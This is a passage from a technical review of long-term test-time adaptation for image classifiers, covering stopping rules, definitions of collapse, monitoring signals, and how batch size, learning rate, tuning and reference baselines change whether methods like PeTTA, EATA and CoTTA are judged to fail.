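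and stops there. If the share of wrong assignments stays at 10%, the classifier is slightly worse but stable. If a harder stretch of data raises the share to 30%, the centre starts moving again, towards 0.6. The movement can itself cause more wrong assignments, and the two centres may eventually merge. A plateau can therefore last as long as conditions stay the same and end when they get harder.

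Even PeTTA may be getting slowly worse. Its mean error on ImageNet-C was 60.5% over 20 visits and 61.0% over 40, which implies about 61.5% for the second 20. This one-point rise may be due to chance, since separate runs of PeTTA differed by about half a point. If the rise is real and continued at the same rate, PeTTA would reach the source model's error after roughly 400 more visits, or 30 million images.

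### A stopping rule

No fixed length is safe for every method, but the published runs support a rule for deciding when to continue. For a recurring stream:

1. Run at least 20 visits and at least 1.5 million images. All seven late failures in the table of crossing times occurred by visit 11 and within 1.05 million images.
2. Compare the error on the last visit with the lowest error on any visit. If it is more than two points higher, double the length of the run and compare again.
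3. Stop early if a method that began better than the source model does worse than it on two visits in a row. None of the seven recovered. A method that begins worse deserves the full 20 visits, because it may improve as RMT did.
4. If the method has a slow-moving teacher, lengthen the run in proportion. Twenty visits at a β of 0.999 correspond to 200 at 0.9999.

The two-point margin gives early warning. In each of the seven failures, the error was more than two points above its lowest value by visit 4, often several visits before it exceeded the source model's error. At visit 20, TRIBE's error on CIFAR-10-C was 2.7 points above its lowest value, so the rule would have required the 40-visit run that revealed its deterioration. Comparing visit 20 with visit 10 would have shown no change.

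PeTTA, ROID and RDumb did not exceed the margin on any recurring stream, though PeTTA came within 0.1 points of it on ImageNet-C. Because the margin comes from the same runs it separates so well, testers should check it against the variation between random seeds in their own experiments.

CCC needs a wider margin because the model never sees the same images again. When Hoang and colleagues divided their CCC run into 12 parts, PeTTA's error varied between 62% and 68% with no clear trend. A practical order is to screen methods on a recurring stream, run those that pass on one full CCC-Medium stream, and use the other 26 runs only for methods that pass both tests. CCC-Medium is a better first choice than CCC-Easy, on which ETA stayed seven points above the source model.

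## Deciding whether a model has collapsed

Any rule for ending a run depends on what counts as failure. Researchers use "collapse" in two senses, one about accuracy and the other about which classes a model still predicts, and a run can collapse in one sense but not the other.

### Falling below the source model, or losing classes

Press and colleagues consider a model collapsed if its classification accuracy falls below that of a pretrained model that does not adapt. This is the usual definition, and it requires only the two accuracy figures.

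Hoang and colleagues define collapse by the model's predictions instead. Let Yₜ be the true class of an image at step t and Ŷₜ the class that the model predicts. The model has collapsed from step τ if there is a set S of classes such that

Pr(Yₜ ∈ S) > 0, but Pr(Ŷₜ ∈ S) → 0 as t → τ.

Images of these classes keep arriving, but the model stops predicting them. Hoang and colleagues regard this state as permanent unless someone restores the source weights. Their toy classifier shows why. It keeps a moving average of each class's centre and updates a centre only when it assigns data to that class, so a class it no longer predicts can't recover. The loss may not be permanent in a neural network, because classes share weights and updates on other classes might bring a lost one back.

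No finite test can establish a limit, so testers count predictions instead. If a model never predicts "cat" in 150,000 images, its probability of predicting "cat" on any one image is very likely below 3/150,000, or 0.002%, provided the images are roughly independent.

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* uses "collapse" in both senses. Its introduction describes collapse as predicting only a few classes for all inputs, while its main results table marks any score below the source model's as a collapse.

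A model can stop predicting several classes and still score higher than the source model. It gets every image of a lost class wrong, so with ten balanced classes, each lost class lowers its highest possible accuracy by ten points. On CIFAR-10-C, where the source model scores 56.5%, a model that has lost one class can still score up to 90%, and it must lose five before its accuracy is certain to be below the source model's. On ImageNet-C, where the source model scores 18%, it must lose 821 of the 1,000 classes.

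The table shows the error rates, in percent, of five methods on recurring streams. The 109-class stream consists of clip art, infographics, paintings and sketches.

| Method and stream | Visit 1 | Visit 20 | Source model | Rise from best visit to visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROID, CIFAR-10-C | 72.7 | 72.7 | 43.5 | 0.3 |
| TRIBE, CIFAR-100-C | 33.8 | 44.9 | 46.5 | 11.6 |
| SAR, 109 classes | 59.1 | 66.9 | 67.5 | At least 7.8 |
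| EATA, ImageNet-C | 60.4 | 99.0 | 82.0 | 39.7 |
| PeTTA, ImageNet-C | 65.3 | 60.2 | 82.0 | 1.1 |

ROID's error on CIFAR-10-C counts as a collapse by the accuracy definition, even though it stayed flat. Hoang and colleagues call the method stable and say that it failed to adapt to the correlated labels from the start. They say the same of RMT and MECTA, which fits RMT on this stream but not MECTA, whose error rose from 72.2% to 88.8%, close to the 90% expected from random guessing. These error rates don't show whether any class disappeared from the predictions.

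SAR, by contrast, began 8.3 points better than the source model and ended 0.6 points better, so it lost over 90% of its lead without collapsing by the accuracy definition. A tester who reports only whether a method collapsed would fail ROID and pass SAR, even though only SAR was getting worse. Testers can tell these two problems apart by reporting both the gap to the source model and the change from the method's own best visit.

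### Which model to compare with

The source model is one possible reference, but on some streams it is easy to beat. Sójka and colleagues ran SAR on a CCC-Medium stream, where it scored 22.3%, 5.5 points above the source model but 5.0 points below the batch-statistics baseline. Switching off SAR's learning and keeping only the recomputed statistics would have worked better on that stream.

The table gives mean accuracies in percent for this case and three others in which the verdict depends on which of the two references is used. The CCC-Easy row is from Press and colleagues, and the other rows are from Sójka and colleagues.

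| Stream | Batch size | Method | Method's accuracy | Source model | Batch-statistics baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC-Medium, one run | 64 | SAR | 22.3 | 16.8 | 27.3 |
| CCC-Easy, nine runs | 64 | ETA | 41.4 | 34.1 | 42.6 |
| CIFAR-10-C, 20 passes | 64 | EATA | 61.6 | 56.5 | 79.1 |
| DomainNet, 20 passes | 10 | SAR | 50.8 | 54.7 | 49.6 |

On CIFAR-10-C, EATA is five points above the source model, so its result doesn't count as a collapse, but it is 17.5 points below the batch-statistics baseline, which never changes a weight. The reverse happened on DomainNet, where SAR was slightly above the batch-statistics baseline but below the source model. With only ten images per batch, recomputing the statistics lost more accuracy than the learning gained.

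A method worth deploying should beat both references. However, its gap to the batch-statistics baseline isolates the effect of learning only if the method and the baseline normalize in the same way.

Neither reference is ideal when labels are temporally correlated, because an unbalanced batch distorts its own statistics. Hoang and colleagues include LAME, which corrects the model's predictions without changing its weights, so it can't deteriorate through its own updates. On CIFAR-100-C, LAME's error was 40.5%, compared with 46.5% for the source model. TRIBE's error stayed below the source model's for all 20 visits but rose above LAME's on visit 12. MECTA's average error was 44.2%, lower than the source model's but higher than LAME's. LAME isn't always the stricter reference, since its error on DomainNet was 45.6%, slightly higher than the source model's 45.3%.

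### Six ways to summarize one run

EATA's run on the recurring ImageNet-C stream shows how much the judgment of collapse depends on the choice of summary. The source model's error is 82.0%. In the table, the window is the average of the current visit and the two before it, and the running mean covers all visits so far. All figures are error rates in percent except the last column, which is in percentage points.

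| Visit | Error on this visit | Three-visit window | Running mean | Rise from best visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.4 | – | 60.4 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 59.3 | – | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 65.4 | 61.7 | 61.7 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 72.6 | 65.8 | 64.4 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 79.1 | 72.4 | 67.4 | 19.8 |
| 6 | 84.2 | 78.6 | 70.2 | 24.9 |
| 7 | 88.7 | 84.0 | 72.8 | 29.4 |
| 11 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 81.1 | 38.4 |
| 12 | 98.1 | 97.6 | 82.5 | 38.8 |
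| 20 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 89.0 | 39.7 |

The mean error over the whole stream, 89.0%, leads to the right conclusion about whether EATA collapsed but obscures how its performance changed. EATA was 3 to 23 points better than the source model for five visits, then misclassified more than 97% of images for the last ten.

The running mean reacts slowly because it still includes the low errors from early visits. It first exceeds 82.0% on visit 12, six visits (450,000 images) after the error on a single visit did. If the run had ended after visit 11, the running mean would have been 81.1%, and EATA would have been judged not to have collapsed even though it was misclassifying 97.7% of images by then. Hoang and colleagues' main graph shows running means in bold and errors on individual conditions as faint lines, so a reader needs to look at the faint lines to see when a method fails.

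A window drops old results, so it reacts sooner. The error over the three-visit window passes the source model's error on visit 7, one visit late. Shorter windows react faster but are noisier. At an accuracy of 18%, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points for 5,000 images and 4.8 points for a single batch of 64. The standard error is probably larger when labels are correlated, because mistakes on one class arrive together. A window shorter than a visit also covers only some of the corruptions, so the tester has to compare its error with the source model's error on the same images.

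The error on the last visit, 99.0%, shows the state in which the run left the model but not how it got there, and it can miss a bad stretch earlier on. RMT's error on ImageNet-C, for example, was 68.3% on visit 8, rose to 76.8% on visit 14 and fell to 74.7% by visit 20. Reporting the first visit as well doesn't solve the problem. On the 109-class stream in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, CoTTA's accuracy was 41.8% on the first visit and 40.6% on the last, which looks like a small decline. But its accuracy averaged 43.9% over all 20 visits, so it must have risen above 44% at some point and then fallen by at least 3.6 points.

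The rise in error from the best visit gives the earliest warning. For EATA, it was already 6.1 points on visit 3, when the error was still far below the source model's. Chance biases this measure, as it does the retention measure for recurring streams. If a method's error varies randomly around a constant level with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the last of 20 visits will on average be 1.3 points worse than the best one. A small rise is therefore not evidence of deterioration.

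The crossing time is the point at which a method's error first exceeds the source model's. EATA's average error per visit first does so on visit 6, and linear interpolation between the midpoints of visits 5 and 6 gives an estimated crossing time of about 380,000 images. Crossing time is useful for comparing methods on one stream, but it is undefined for a method such as ROID on CIFAR-10-C, whose error started above the source model's.

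A plot of the error on each visit, with both references as horizontal lines, covers all of this, which no single number does. The plot takes up little space in a paper.

### Signs of how a model is failing

Accuracy measures how often a model is wrong but not in what way, and a deployed system has no labels to compute it from. Researchers have therefore tried several other measures.

| Measure | True labels needed | What else the tester needs |
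|---|---|---|
| Prediction histogram | No | The expected mix of classes |
| Confusion matrix | Yes | Nothing |
| Negative flip rate | Yes | The source model's predictions |
| Effective rank of the features | No | A stored sample of images |
| Prediction concentration | No | A normal level for comparison |
| Feature divergence | No | Feature averages from images like the source data |
| Size of the weights | No | Their starting values |

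**Histograms and confusion matrices.** A prediction histogram counts how often the model predicts each class. Hoang and colleagues plotted one over RoTTA's 20 visits to CIFAR-10-C, and a few classes gradually came to dominate the predictions. A confusion matrix also splits these counts by true class. By the last visit, RoTTA was labelling almost every animal "deer" and vehicles "airplane". Classes with similar features in the source model were the most likely to merge, so the pattern was partly predictable.

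But RoTTA still predicted some of the other classes. It classified 29.7% of images correctly on that visit, whereas a model that predicts only two of ten balanced classes can classify at most 20% correctly.

A histogram of a model's predictions should cover every class. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* tracked ten randomly chosen classes while ETA adapted to CCC-Hard. After an abrupt loss of diversity, ETA stopped predicting any of the ten. If it had still been predicting 26% of the 1,000 classes, there would have been about a 5% chance that none of those were among the ten. ETA had therefore probably stopped predicting most classes, but ten classes are too few to show how many it still predicted.

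**Negative flip rate.** This is the share of images that the source model classifies correctly and the adapted model gets wrong:

NFR = (1/N) Σ 1(ŷ⁰ᵢ = yᵢ and ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the true class of image i, ŷ⁰ᵢ is the source model's prediction, ŷᵢ is the adapted model's prediction, and the function 1(·) equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. The negative flip rate can show that the adapted model is getting more of the source model's correct answers wrong even as its overall accuracy rises. Suppose the source model classifies 18 of 100 images correctly. Early in a run, the adapted model gets 3 of those 18 wrong but 30 others right, for an accuracy of 45%. Later it gets 6 of the 18 wrong but 38 others right, for an accuracy of 50%. The negative flip rate has doubled over the same period, from 3% to 6%.

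Sójka and colleagues found something like this with CoTTA, whose negative flip rate kept rising over 20 passes of ImageNet-C even though no other method had a higher mean accuracy there. They suggest that a long enough run could therefore end in collapse. The warning is reasonable, but collapse is not certain, since the gains may continue to outweigh the losses. The negative flip rate also can't exceed the source model's accuracy, which is only about 1.5% on CCC-Hard, so it is nearly useless there.

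**Effective rank.** When a model stops distinguishing between classes, its internal features may become more alike. To measure this, Sójka and colleagues took 150 images, balanced across the conditions in the stream, and ran them through the adapting student every 50 batches. They arranged the features in a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how strongly the features extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares pᵢ, and

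effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

If four directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 1.2.

The effective rank dropped markedly, for example by half, in four of the six collapses that Sójka and colleagues examined at a batch size of 64, and declined only slightly in the other two. Two of the four marked drops occurred with CoTTA and PETAL on CIFAR-10-C. Their mean accuracies were only 0.5 and 0.2 points below the source model's, so the effective rank revealed damage that mean accuracy barely showed. The six cases don't include the same methods' collapses on CCC. Sójka and colleagues also don't report how often the effective rank halves in runs that don't collapse, which a tester would need to know before using a halving as an alarm.

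The measure adds only about 5% to the number of images the model processes. But a deployed system could not build the same sample in advance, because it would need images from conditions that had not yet occurred.

**Prediction concentration.** *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* uses a score that a system can compute from each batch. It averages the logits, the raw class scores before they become probabilities, over all images in the batch. It then converts the averages into probabilities p̂_c and computes

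C = Σ p̂_c log p̂_c.

C is the negative entropy of the averaged prediction. With 1,000 classes, it ranges from −6.91, when the probability is spread evenly across classes, to 0, when one class has all of it. A higher C means more concentrated predictions and a greater risk of collapse.

Averaging the logits gives confident predictions more weight than averaging the probabilities. For example, if two images have logits of (6, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) over three classes, the average is (3, 0.5, 0). The first class then has a probability of 0.88, and the score is −0.44. Averaging the probabilities instead would give the first class 0.60 and a score of −0.90.

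The paper reports a correlation of 0.88 between this score and ETA's accuracy on CCC-Hard, but the correlation should be negative if higher scores accompany lower accuracy, as the paper argues. The published figure is probably the absolute value, or else the calculation used ordinary entropy. Anyone reusing the score should check whether it rises or falls with accuracy before setting a threshold.

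The correlation also doesn't establish that the score rises before accuracy falls, which an early warning would need to do. The plot doesn't show the order of the points. The paper uses ETA and CCC-Hard because that combination collapses clearly, so a strong correlation could arise simply because the score differs between healthy and collapsed models. The correlation fell to 0.85 without the largest logit in each batch and to 0.77 without the largest 10%, so a few extreme values don't explain it.

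**Feature divergence.** PeTTA monitors how far the average features of each predicted class have moved from their source values. With d² as the squared distance, scaled by how much each feature normally varies, the measure is

γ = 1 − exp(−d²).

γ is 0 when the average is unchanged and approaches 1 as the distance grows. Hoang and colleagues report that γ rose rapidly to its maximum in every weakened version of PeTTA that collapsed. Because of the exponential, γ is 0.63 when d² is 1 and already 0.993 when d² is 5, so drift beyond that point barely changes γ.

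**Size of the weights.** Larger weights widen the gaps between class scores and so lower entropy, which makes weight growth worth monitoring in methods that minimize entropy. Press and colleagues predicted this growth from their toy classifier and then found it in a ResNet-50 running ETA on CCC-Medium. The weights grew in all layers and kept growing long after the collapse, but the growth became visible only after accuracy had fallen, too late to be useful as a warning. Press and colleagues conclude that penalizing large weight changes is not enough to prevent collapse.

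### When unbalanced labels look like collapse

A concentrated histogram is suspicious only if the images are varied. In a stream with temporally correlated labels, a batch of 64 might contain 57 cats, and a perfect model would predict "cat" 57 times.

The toy classifier of Hoang and colleagues makes the ambiguity exact. It has two classes, and all its mistakes consist of putting members of class 1 into class 0. If p₀ is the true share of class 0 and ε is the share of class-0 predictions that are wrong, the classifier predicts class 0 for a share

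p̂₀ = p₀ / (1 − ε)

of the data. With equal classes and an ε of 0.3, this is 0.5/0.7, or 71%, and the classifier is wrong on 21% of the data. At an ε of 0.5, it predicts class 0 every time and is wrong half the time. But a flawless classifier would also predict class 0 for 71% of the data if 71% of the data belonged to class 0. The histogram is identical in the two cases, so nobody can tell them apart without knowing the true mix.

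In a test, the tester knows how many images of each class the stream contains. Dividing the number of predictions for each class by that number removes the ambiguity between a collapsed model and an unbalanced batch. The tester can also count predictions over a whole pass through a condition, since correlated streams are usually balanced over that length even when single batches are not.

The tester can also keep a separate, balanced set of labelled images and periodically run a throwaway copy of the model on it. If the network uses batch normalization, these images should form their own batches so that images from the test stream don't affect the batch statistics. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* similarly used a single batch with evenly distributed labels to check whether high concentration came from the model or the data.

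A deployed system has to rely on its own history. The paper compares each batch's concentration with a moving average of earlier values, so the threshold rises if the images stay unbalanced for a long time. A sudden run of one class can still cause a false alarm. The paper argues that this does little harm when the alarm triggers a partial reset, and in one CIN-C experiment, a lower threshold that allowed more false alarms even improved accuracy. False alarms matter more when testing a method, because each one means reporting a collapse that did not happen.

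Unbalanced labels can also hide a failure. If nearly every image in a batch shows a truck, recomputing the normalization statistics on that batch partly removes the features that trucks have in common. The model may then spread its predictions over many classes, so the histogram of predictions looks normal even though the error is high. This might have happened to ROID on CIFAR-10-C, and a confusion matrix from its first visit would show whether it did.

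## Settings and comparisons that change the verdict

A method can pass or fail the same long test depending on a few settings. In experiments by Sójka and colleagues, PETAL averaged 36.8% accuracy over 20 passes of ImageNet-C with 64 images per batch, about twice the source model's 18.0%. With 10 images per batch, it averaged 3.9%.

### Batch size

The table gives mean accuracies on ImageNet-C, in percent, for one pass and for 20.

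| Method | 1 pass, batches of 64 | 1 pass, batches of 10 | 20 passes, batches of 64 | 20 passes, batches of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Batch-statistics baseline | 31.4 | 27.0 | 31.4 | 26.9 |
| Tent | 37.3 | 31.2 | 11.1 | 4.7 |
| AdaContrast | 34.8 | 33.3 | 18.8 | 2.3 |
| CoTTA | 36.8 | 26.4 | 52.8 | 3.8 |
| RoTTA | 32.4 | 29.2 | 13.2 | 24.4 |
| PETAL | 32.9 | 20.6 | 36.8 | 3.9 |
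| RDumb | 40.0 | 34.8 | 41.7 | 34.3 |

After one pass, every method beat the source model at batch sizes of both 64 and 10 images. After 20 passes, CoTTA had the highest accuracy in the table at batch size 64 and the second lowest at batch size 10. RoTTA, by contrast, collapsed at 64 but not at 10.

Noisier normalization statistics explain little of this, since the batch-statistics baseline lost only 4.5 points. The number of updates is a more likely cause, because batches of ten give 6.4 times as many adaptation steps for the same images. Sójka and colleagues lowered the learning rate in proportion, which keeps the total movement of the weights roughly constant, but the effects of other settings also depend on the number of steps. With the usual smoothing factor β of 0.999, the source model's share of the teacher's weights halves every 44,000 images at the larger batch size and every 6,900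 at the smaller. A 1,000-step interval between RDumb's resets covers 10,000 images instead of 64,000.

The comparison therefore changes several things at once. A tester who wants to isolate the effect of batch size should convert every per-step setting to the same rate per image. For the teacher, this means raising β from 0.999 to about 0.99984 when the batch shrinks from 64 to 10.

Very small batches can make even an otherwise stable method fail. On one CCC-Easy run in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, ROID scored 49.0% with batches of 64, 16.9% with batches of four and 0.13% with batches of two. The source model scored 33.9%. The paper suggests collecting images into a larger batch, which is practical only if the system can wait before adapting.

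### Learning rate and restoration rate

Sójka and colleagues also multiplied the learning rate by 10 and by 50. These are mean accuracies over 20 passes, in percent:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, 1× | 10× | 50× | ImageNet-C, 1× | 10× | 50× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 56.5 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| AdaContrast | 81.8 | 83.6 | 80.4 | 18.8 | 19.6 | 12.4 |
| CoTTA | 56.0 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 52.8 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
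| RoTTA | 82.3 | 80.6 | 28.9 | 13.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| PETAL | 56.3 | 15.9 | 18.0 | 36.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

AdaContrast tolerated a tenfold increase in learning rate on both datasets, while CoTTA and PETAL tolerated it on neither. Changing the learning rate can also reverse a comparison between methods. On ImageNet-C, CoTTA was 17.4 points ahead of its frozen-teacher version at the default rate and 21.6 points behind it at ten times that rate.

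PETAL's 1× column uses a tenth of the learning rate in the original PETAL paper, because Sójka and colleagues had already reduced it after poor results on long streams. The 10× column therefore uses the original rate, at which PETAL collapsed on both datasets. They write in the appendix that they left PETAL out of this experiment because its penalty becomes unstable at higher rates, yet the results table includes it. Its high-rate figures may therefore reflect numerical failure as well as accumulated errors.

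Lowering the learning rate can make a failing method pass. In a street-scene labelling test, Sójka and colleagues repeated a drive from day to night 20 times. CoTTA's mean intersection over union was 50.9% at its default rate, below the source model's 58.4%. It was 58.0% at a tenth of that rate and 61.5% at a hundredth. But slower learning may only postpone the damage. Under plain gradient descent, a rate ten times lower moves the weights roughly a tenth as far per step, so 20 passes at the new rate are about as demanding as two at the old one. Someone who lowers the rate to prevent collapse should therefore lengthen the test to match, as they would for a slow-moving teacher.

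CoTTA is also sensitive to its restoration rate, so its results are hard to interpret unless that rate is reported. Published descriptions put it at either 1% or 0.1% of weights per step. On 20 passes of ImageNet-C, Sójka and colleagues measured 24.8% accuracy at the higher rate and 52.8% at the lower one. On CIFAR-10-C, more restoration helped, with 73.1% accuracy at a rate of 10% and 56.0%, just below the source model, at 0.1%.

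### Choosing settings without test labels

Trying five learning rates on the test stream and reporting the best result gives the method information it would not have in deployment. Researchers call this oracle tuning.

Sójka and colleagues compared the default learning rate with the best rate on repeated ImageNet-C and the best rate for each test stream. The table gives mean accuracy, in percent, over four streams of 20 passes each: CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-C, DomainNet and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

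| Choice of learning rate | CoTTA, moving teacher | CoTTA, frozen teacher | RoTTA, moving teacher | RoTTA, frozen teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 51.2 | 50.1 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| Best on ImageNet-C | 40.0 | 46.0 | 50.1 | 52.4 |
| Best on each stream | 59.5 | 53.1 | 52.9 | 52.5 |

For both methods, the moving teacher, which benefits more from a well-chosen rate, does better under oracle tuning, but the frozen teacher does better when the rate is tuned on ImageNet-C alone. CoTTA's low average under ImageNet-C tuning comes entirely from CIFAR-10-C, where the transferred rate reduced its accuracy from 56.0% to 11.2%.

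The length of the tuning stream also matters. With a vision transformer on ImageNet-C, Sójka and colleagues chose learning rates on either 20 passes or one, then tested both choices on 20 passes. The source model scored 39.8%.

| Method | Rate chosen on 20 passes | Rate chosen on 1 pass |
|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast | 41.5 | 33.9 |
| CoTTA | 41.7 | 35.3 |
| RoTTA | 40.6 | 37.1 |
| PETAL | 42.8 | 38.4 |

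All four methods beat the source model with the first choice and fell below it with the second. Tuning on a short stream favors fast learning because it misses the damage that comes later. CoTTA's ResNeXt-50 result from the same search looks wrong, however. It scored 42.1% at the rate chosen on 20 passes and 57.1% at the rate chosen on one. The best rate on a stream can't score lower on that stream than another candidate, so the two searches may have covered different rates, or one of the figures may be an error.

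Press and colleagues chose settings using labelled images from the four extra ImageNet-C corruptions, so they needed no labels for the corruption types under test. This assumes that a setting that works on the extra corruptions will also work on CCC, and for EATA it did not. A penalty strength of 100 was best on the extra corruptions but gave 3.8% accuracy on CCC-Hard, compared with 8.7% for the default of 2,000. The tuning and test images are also not fully separate, because both sets come from the same ImageNet validation photographs.

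*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* tuned its method, ASR, on 5% of one CCC-Hard run, or about 375,000 images. The paper calls this run a holdout, but it is also one of the nine CCC-Hard runs in the final results. The overlap doesn't seem to have inflated the score, because with ROID as the base method, ASR beat periodic resets by 6.9 points on the tuning run and by an average of 6.8 on the other eight.

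A more serious assumption is that the tester knows in advance what kind of difficulty the model will face. Of five candidate formulas for ASR's threshold, the one with the highest accuracy on CCC-Easy, 51.48%, scored 0.31% on CCC-Hard, so tuning on CCC-Easy would have selected a version that collapses there. This is a good reason to tune on a hard stream, but a deployed system may meet conditions harder than any the tester tried. ASR's settings also depended on the network. Three of the seven had different values for the vision transformer, including one that changed from 20 to 0.1.

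Nobody has a reliable way to choose these settings without labels. Sójka and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Cygert and colleagues on unsupervised model selection, but describe the problem as open. Entropy is a poor guide because a collapsed model can be very confident. Checking how varied the predictions are would rule out many collapsed models, but a learning rate of zero would also pass. For now, the fairest procedure is probably to commit to the published defaults before the test, then show how the result changes at higher and lower learning rates.

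### When two groups test the same method

Even papers that test the same method on the same benchmark can reach different conclusions about whether it collapses. The 2023 columns below are from Press and colleagues, and the 2026 columns are from *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*. Each figure is the mean percent accuracy of a ResNet-50 over nine runs.

| Method | CCC-Medium, 2023 | CCC-Medium, 2026 | CCC-Hard, 2023 | CCC-Hard, 2026 |
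|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 17.3 | 16.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| RDumb | 38.9 | 39.4 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| CoTTA | 7.7 | 9.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| ETA | 1.1 | 19.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| EATA | 35.4 | 39.2 | 8.7 | 0.8 |

The two sets of scores for the source model and RDumb agree to within about half a point, so the streams and the networks are almost certainly equivalent. RDumb uses ETA's loss and resets every 1,000 steps, so its matching scores suggest that the two versions of ETA behave alike over that span. Without resets, the two versions' scores on CCC-Medium differ by 18 points. Small differences in code or settings can grow over about 117,000 steps, and ETA seems to be close to a tipping point on this stream. In the 2026 paper, its accuracy on individual runs ranged from 3.4% to 28.4%.

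The 2026 version of EATA scored higher than Press and colleagues' version on CIN-C (47.8% against 41.8%), CCC-Easy and CCC-Medium, and collapsed only on CCC-Hard. A weaker penalty on changing important weights would have this effect, because it lets the model adapt further on manageable images but protects it less on very hard ones. The two versions may also protect different weights. Press and colleagues estimated which weights were important from test images, while the 2026 experiments used a shared code library from Marsden and colleagues, which may follow EATA's official code and use clean images. Testing both estimation methods at several penalty strengths would separate the two explanations.

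PeTTA's results differ even more. Its average accuracy on CCC was about 36% in Hoang and colleagues' paper, 22.6% on CCC-Medium in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, and 13.4% in Sójka and colleagues' tests. Only the last result counts as a collapse, because it is below the source model's 16.8% in the same tests.

Part of the gap between the two later papers' PeTTA scores comes from the choice of run. Sójka and colleagues used a single run at the fastest speed. In the other paper's three CCC-Medium runs at that speed, PeTTA scored between 19.3% and 19.7%, which reduces the gap from nine points to six. The same adjustment brings the two papers' scores for other methods close together. EATA scored 36.3% in Sójka and colleagues' test and between 36.9% and 37.4% in the matching runs. RDumb scored 37.0% in their test and between 37.5% and 37.8% in the matching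 runs.

Difficulty and speed don't explain the 36%. The source model's error in Hoang and colleagues' test was about 83%, which matches CCC-Medium, and PeTTA's best CCC-Medium result in the 2026 paper, at the slowest speed, was 27.3%. Hoang and colleagues' run was shorter, but that is also unlikely to be the cause, because PeTTA's error stayed level throughout.

The settings are a better candidate. PeTTA penalizes weights that move away from the source model. In Hoang and colleagues' own tests on ImageNet-C, changing how it measures that distance raised the error from 60.5% to 70.8%. PeTTA also needs the mean and spread of the source model's features for each class, which Hoang and colleagues describe computing from either the whole training set or a smaller unlabelled sample of similar images. With 1,000 classes, a small sample would leave few images per class and give poor estimates.

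The code that PeTTA shares with RoTTA is another possible cause. PeTTA takes its image memory and normalization layer from RoTTA, which also did worse in the later papers. RoTTA averaged about 5% in Hoang and colleagues' shortened CCC run. Even if it had classified every remaining image wrongly, it would have averaged about 3.4% over a full run. The replications measured 1.8% and 1.1%. A fault in one group's version of PeTTA's own additions would not produce this difference. Sójka and colleagues' version also did not fail everywhere. It averaged 36.9% over 20 passes of ImageNet-C, fairly close to the 39.5% that Hoang and colleagues measured with correlated labels.

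Other disagreements have simpler explanations. PETAL scored 13.1% on CCC in Sójka and colleagues' test and about 2% in the matching runs of the other paper. The reduced learning rate could easily account for the difference. To save time, Sójka and colleagues also had CoTTA use one altered copy of each image instead of averaging its predictions over 32. Using all 32 raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, but the model still ended below the source model. CoTTA's mean accuracy in the main results was only 0.5 points below the source model's, so a verdict based on the mean could depend on this shortcut.

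### RDumb as a required comparison

RDumb discards all its updates every 1,000 steps. A method that carries its updates forward for millions of images should be more accurate than RDumb. If it isn't, keeping the updates that long is not helping, even if the method's accuracy never falls below the source model's.

The comparison is fair only if RDumb runs with a sensible interval. Press and colleagues chose theirs on the held-out corruptions:

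| Steps between resets | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 125 | 42.1 |
| 1,000 | 46.7 |
| 2,000 | 46.4 |

Doubling the reset interval from 1,000 steps lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, while cutting it to 125 lowered accuracy by 4.6. The shorter interval probably does more harm because the model needs time to readapt after each reset. On CCC-Hard, *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* found that about 40% of RDumb's resets lowered accuracy, and that the model then took 214 steps on average to regain its earlier level. An interval of 125 steps would often end before the model had recovered.

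Hoang and colleagues built their version of RDumb on RoTTA instead of ETA and describe a much shorter reset interval of 1,000 images, or about 16 steps at 64 images per step. They may have meant 1,000 steps, but their results suggest otherwise. RDumb's error on the recurring ImageNet-C stream was 72.8% with the interval they describe and 67.6% with a reset every 75,000 images, or once per visit. Resetting every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images, should have given an error close to 67.6%.

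PeTTA's error on the same stream was 60.5%, so the longer reset interval cuts its lead over RDumb from 12.3 points to 7.1. A different base method could close the remaining gap. EATA, a close relative of ETA, had an error of 60.4% on its first visit to this stream. Restoring its source weights before every visit would presumably keep its error near that level, matching PeTTA's. This would not work on the recurring CIFAR-10-C stream, where EATA did far worse than the source model from the first visit. RoTTA is the better base there, so a tester may need to try more than one base method.

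The mismatch also affects the CCC results. Hoang and colleagues report an accuracy of about 25% for RDumb and 36% for PeTTA. The original RDumb scored 38.9% on CCC-Medium, which would put PeTTA about three points behind.

Press and colleagues give two different optimizers for RDumb: Adam in their description of the method, and SGD with a learning rate of 0.00025 in their experimental setup. Sójka and colleagues used SGD at that rate on ImageNet-C and CCC. Their RDumb results on CCC are close to the original ones, so SGD is the safer choice for reproducing the original results.

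A second useful control applies the same periodic resets to the method under test. This keeps the loss and the other settings fixed and changes only how long the model remembers. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* did this for several methods, including CMF, an extension of ROID in which the source copy also changes gradually. The accuracies are in percent:

| Method | CCC-Medium, no resets | CCC-Medium, with resets | CCC-Hard, no resets | CCC-Hard, with resets |
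|---|---|---|---|---|
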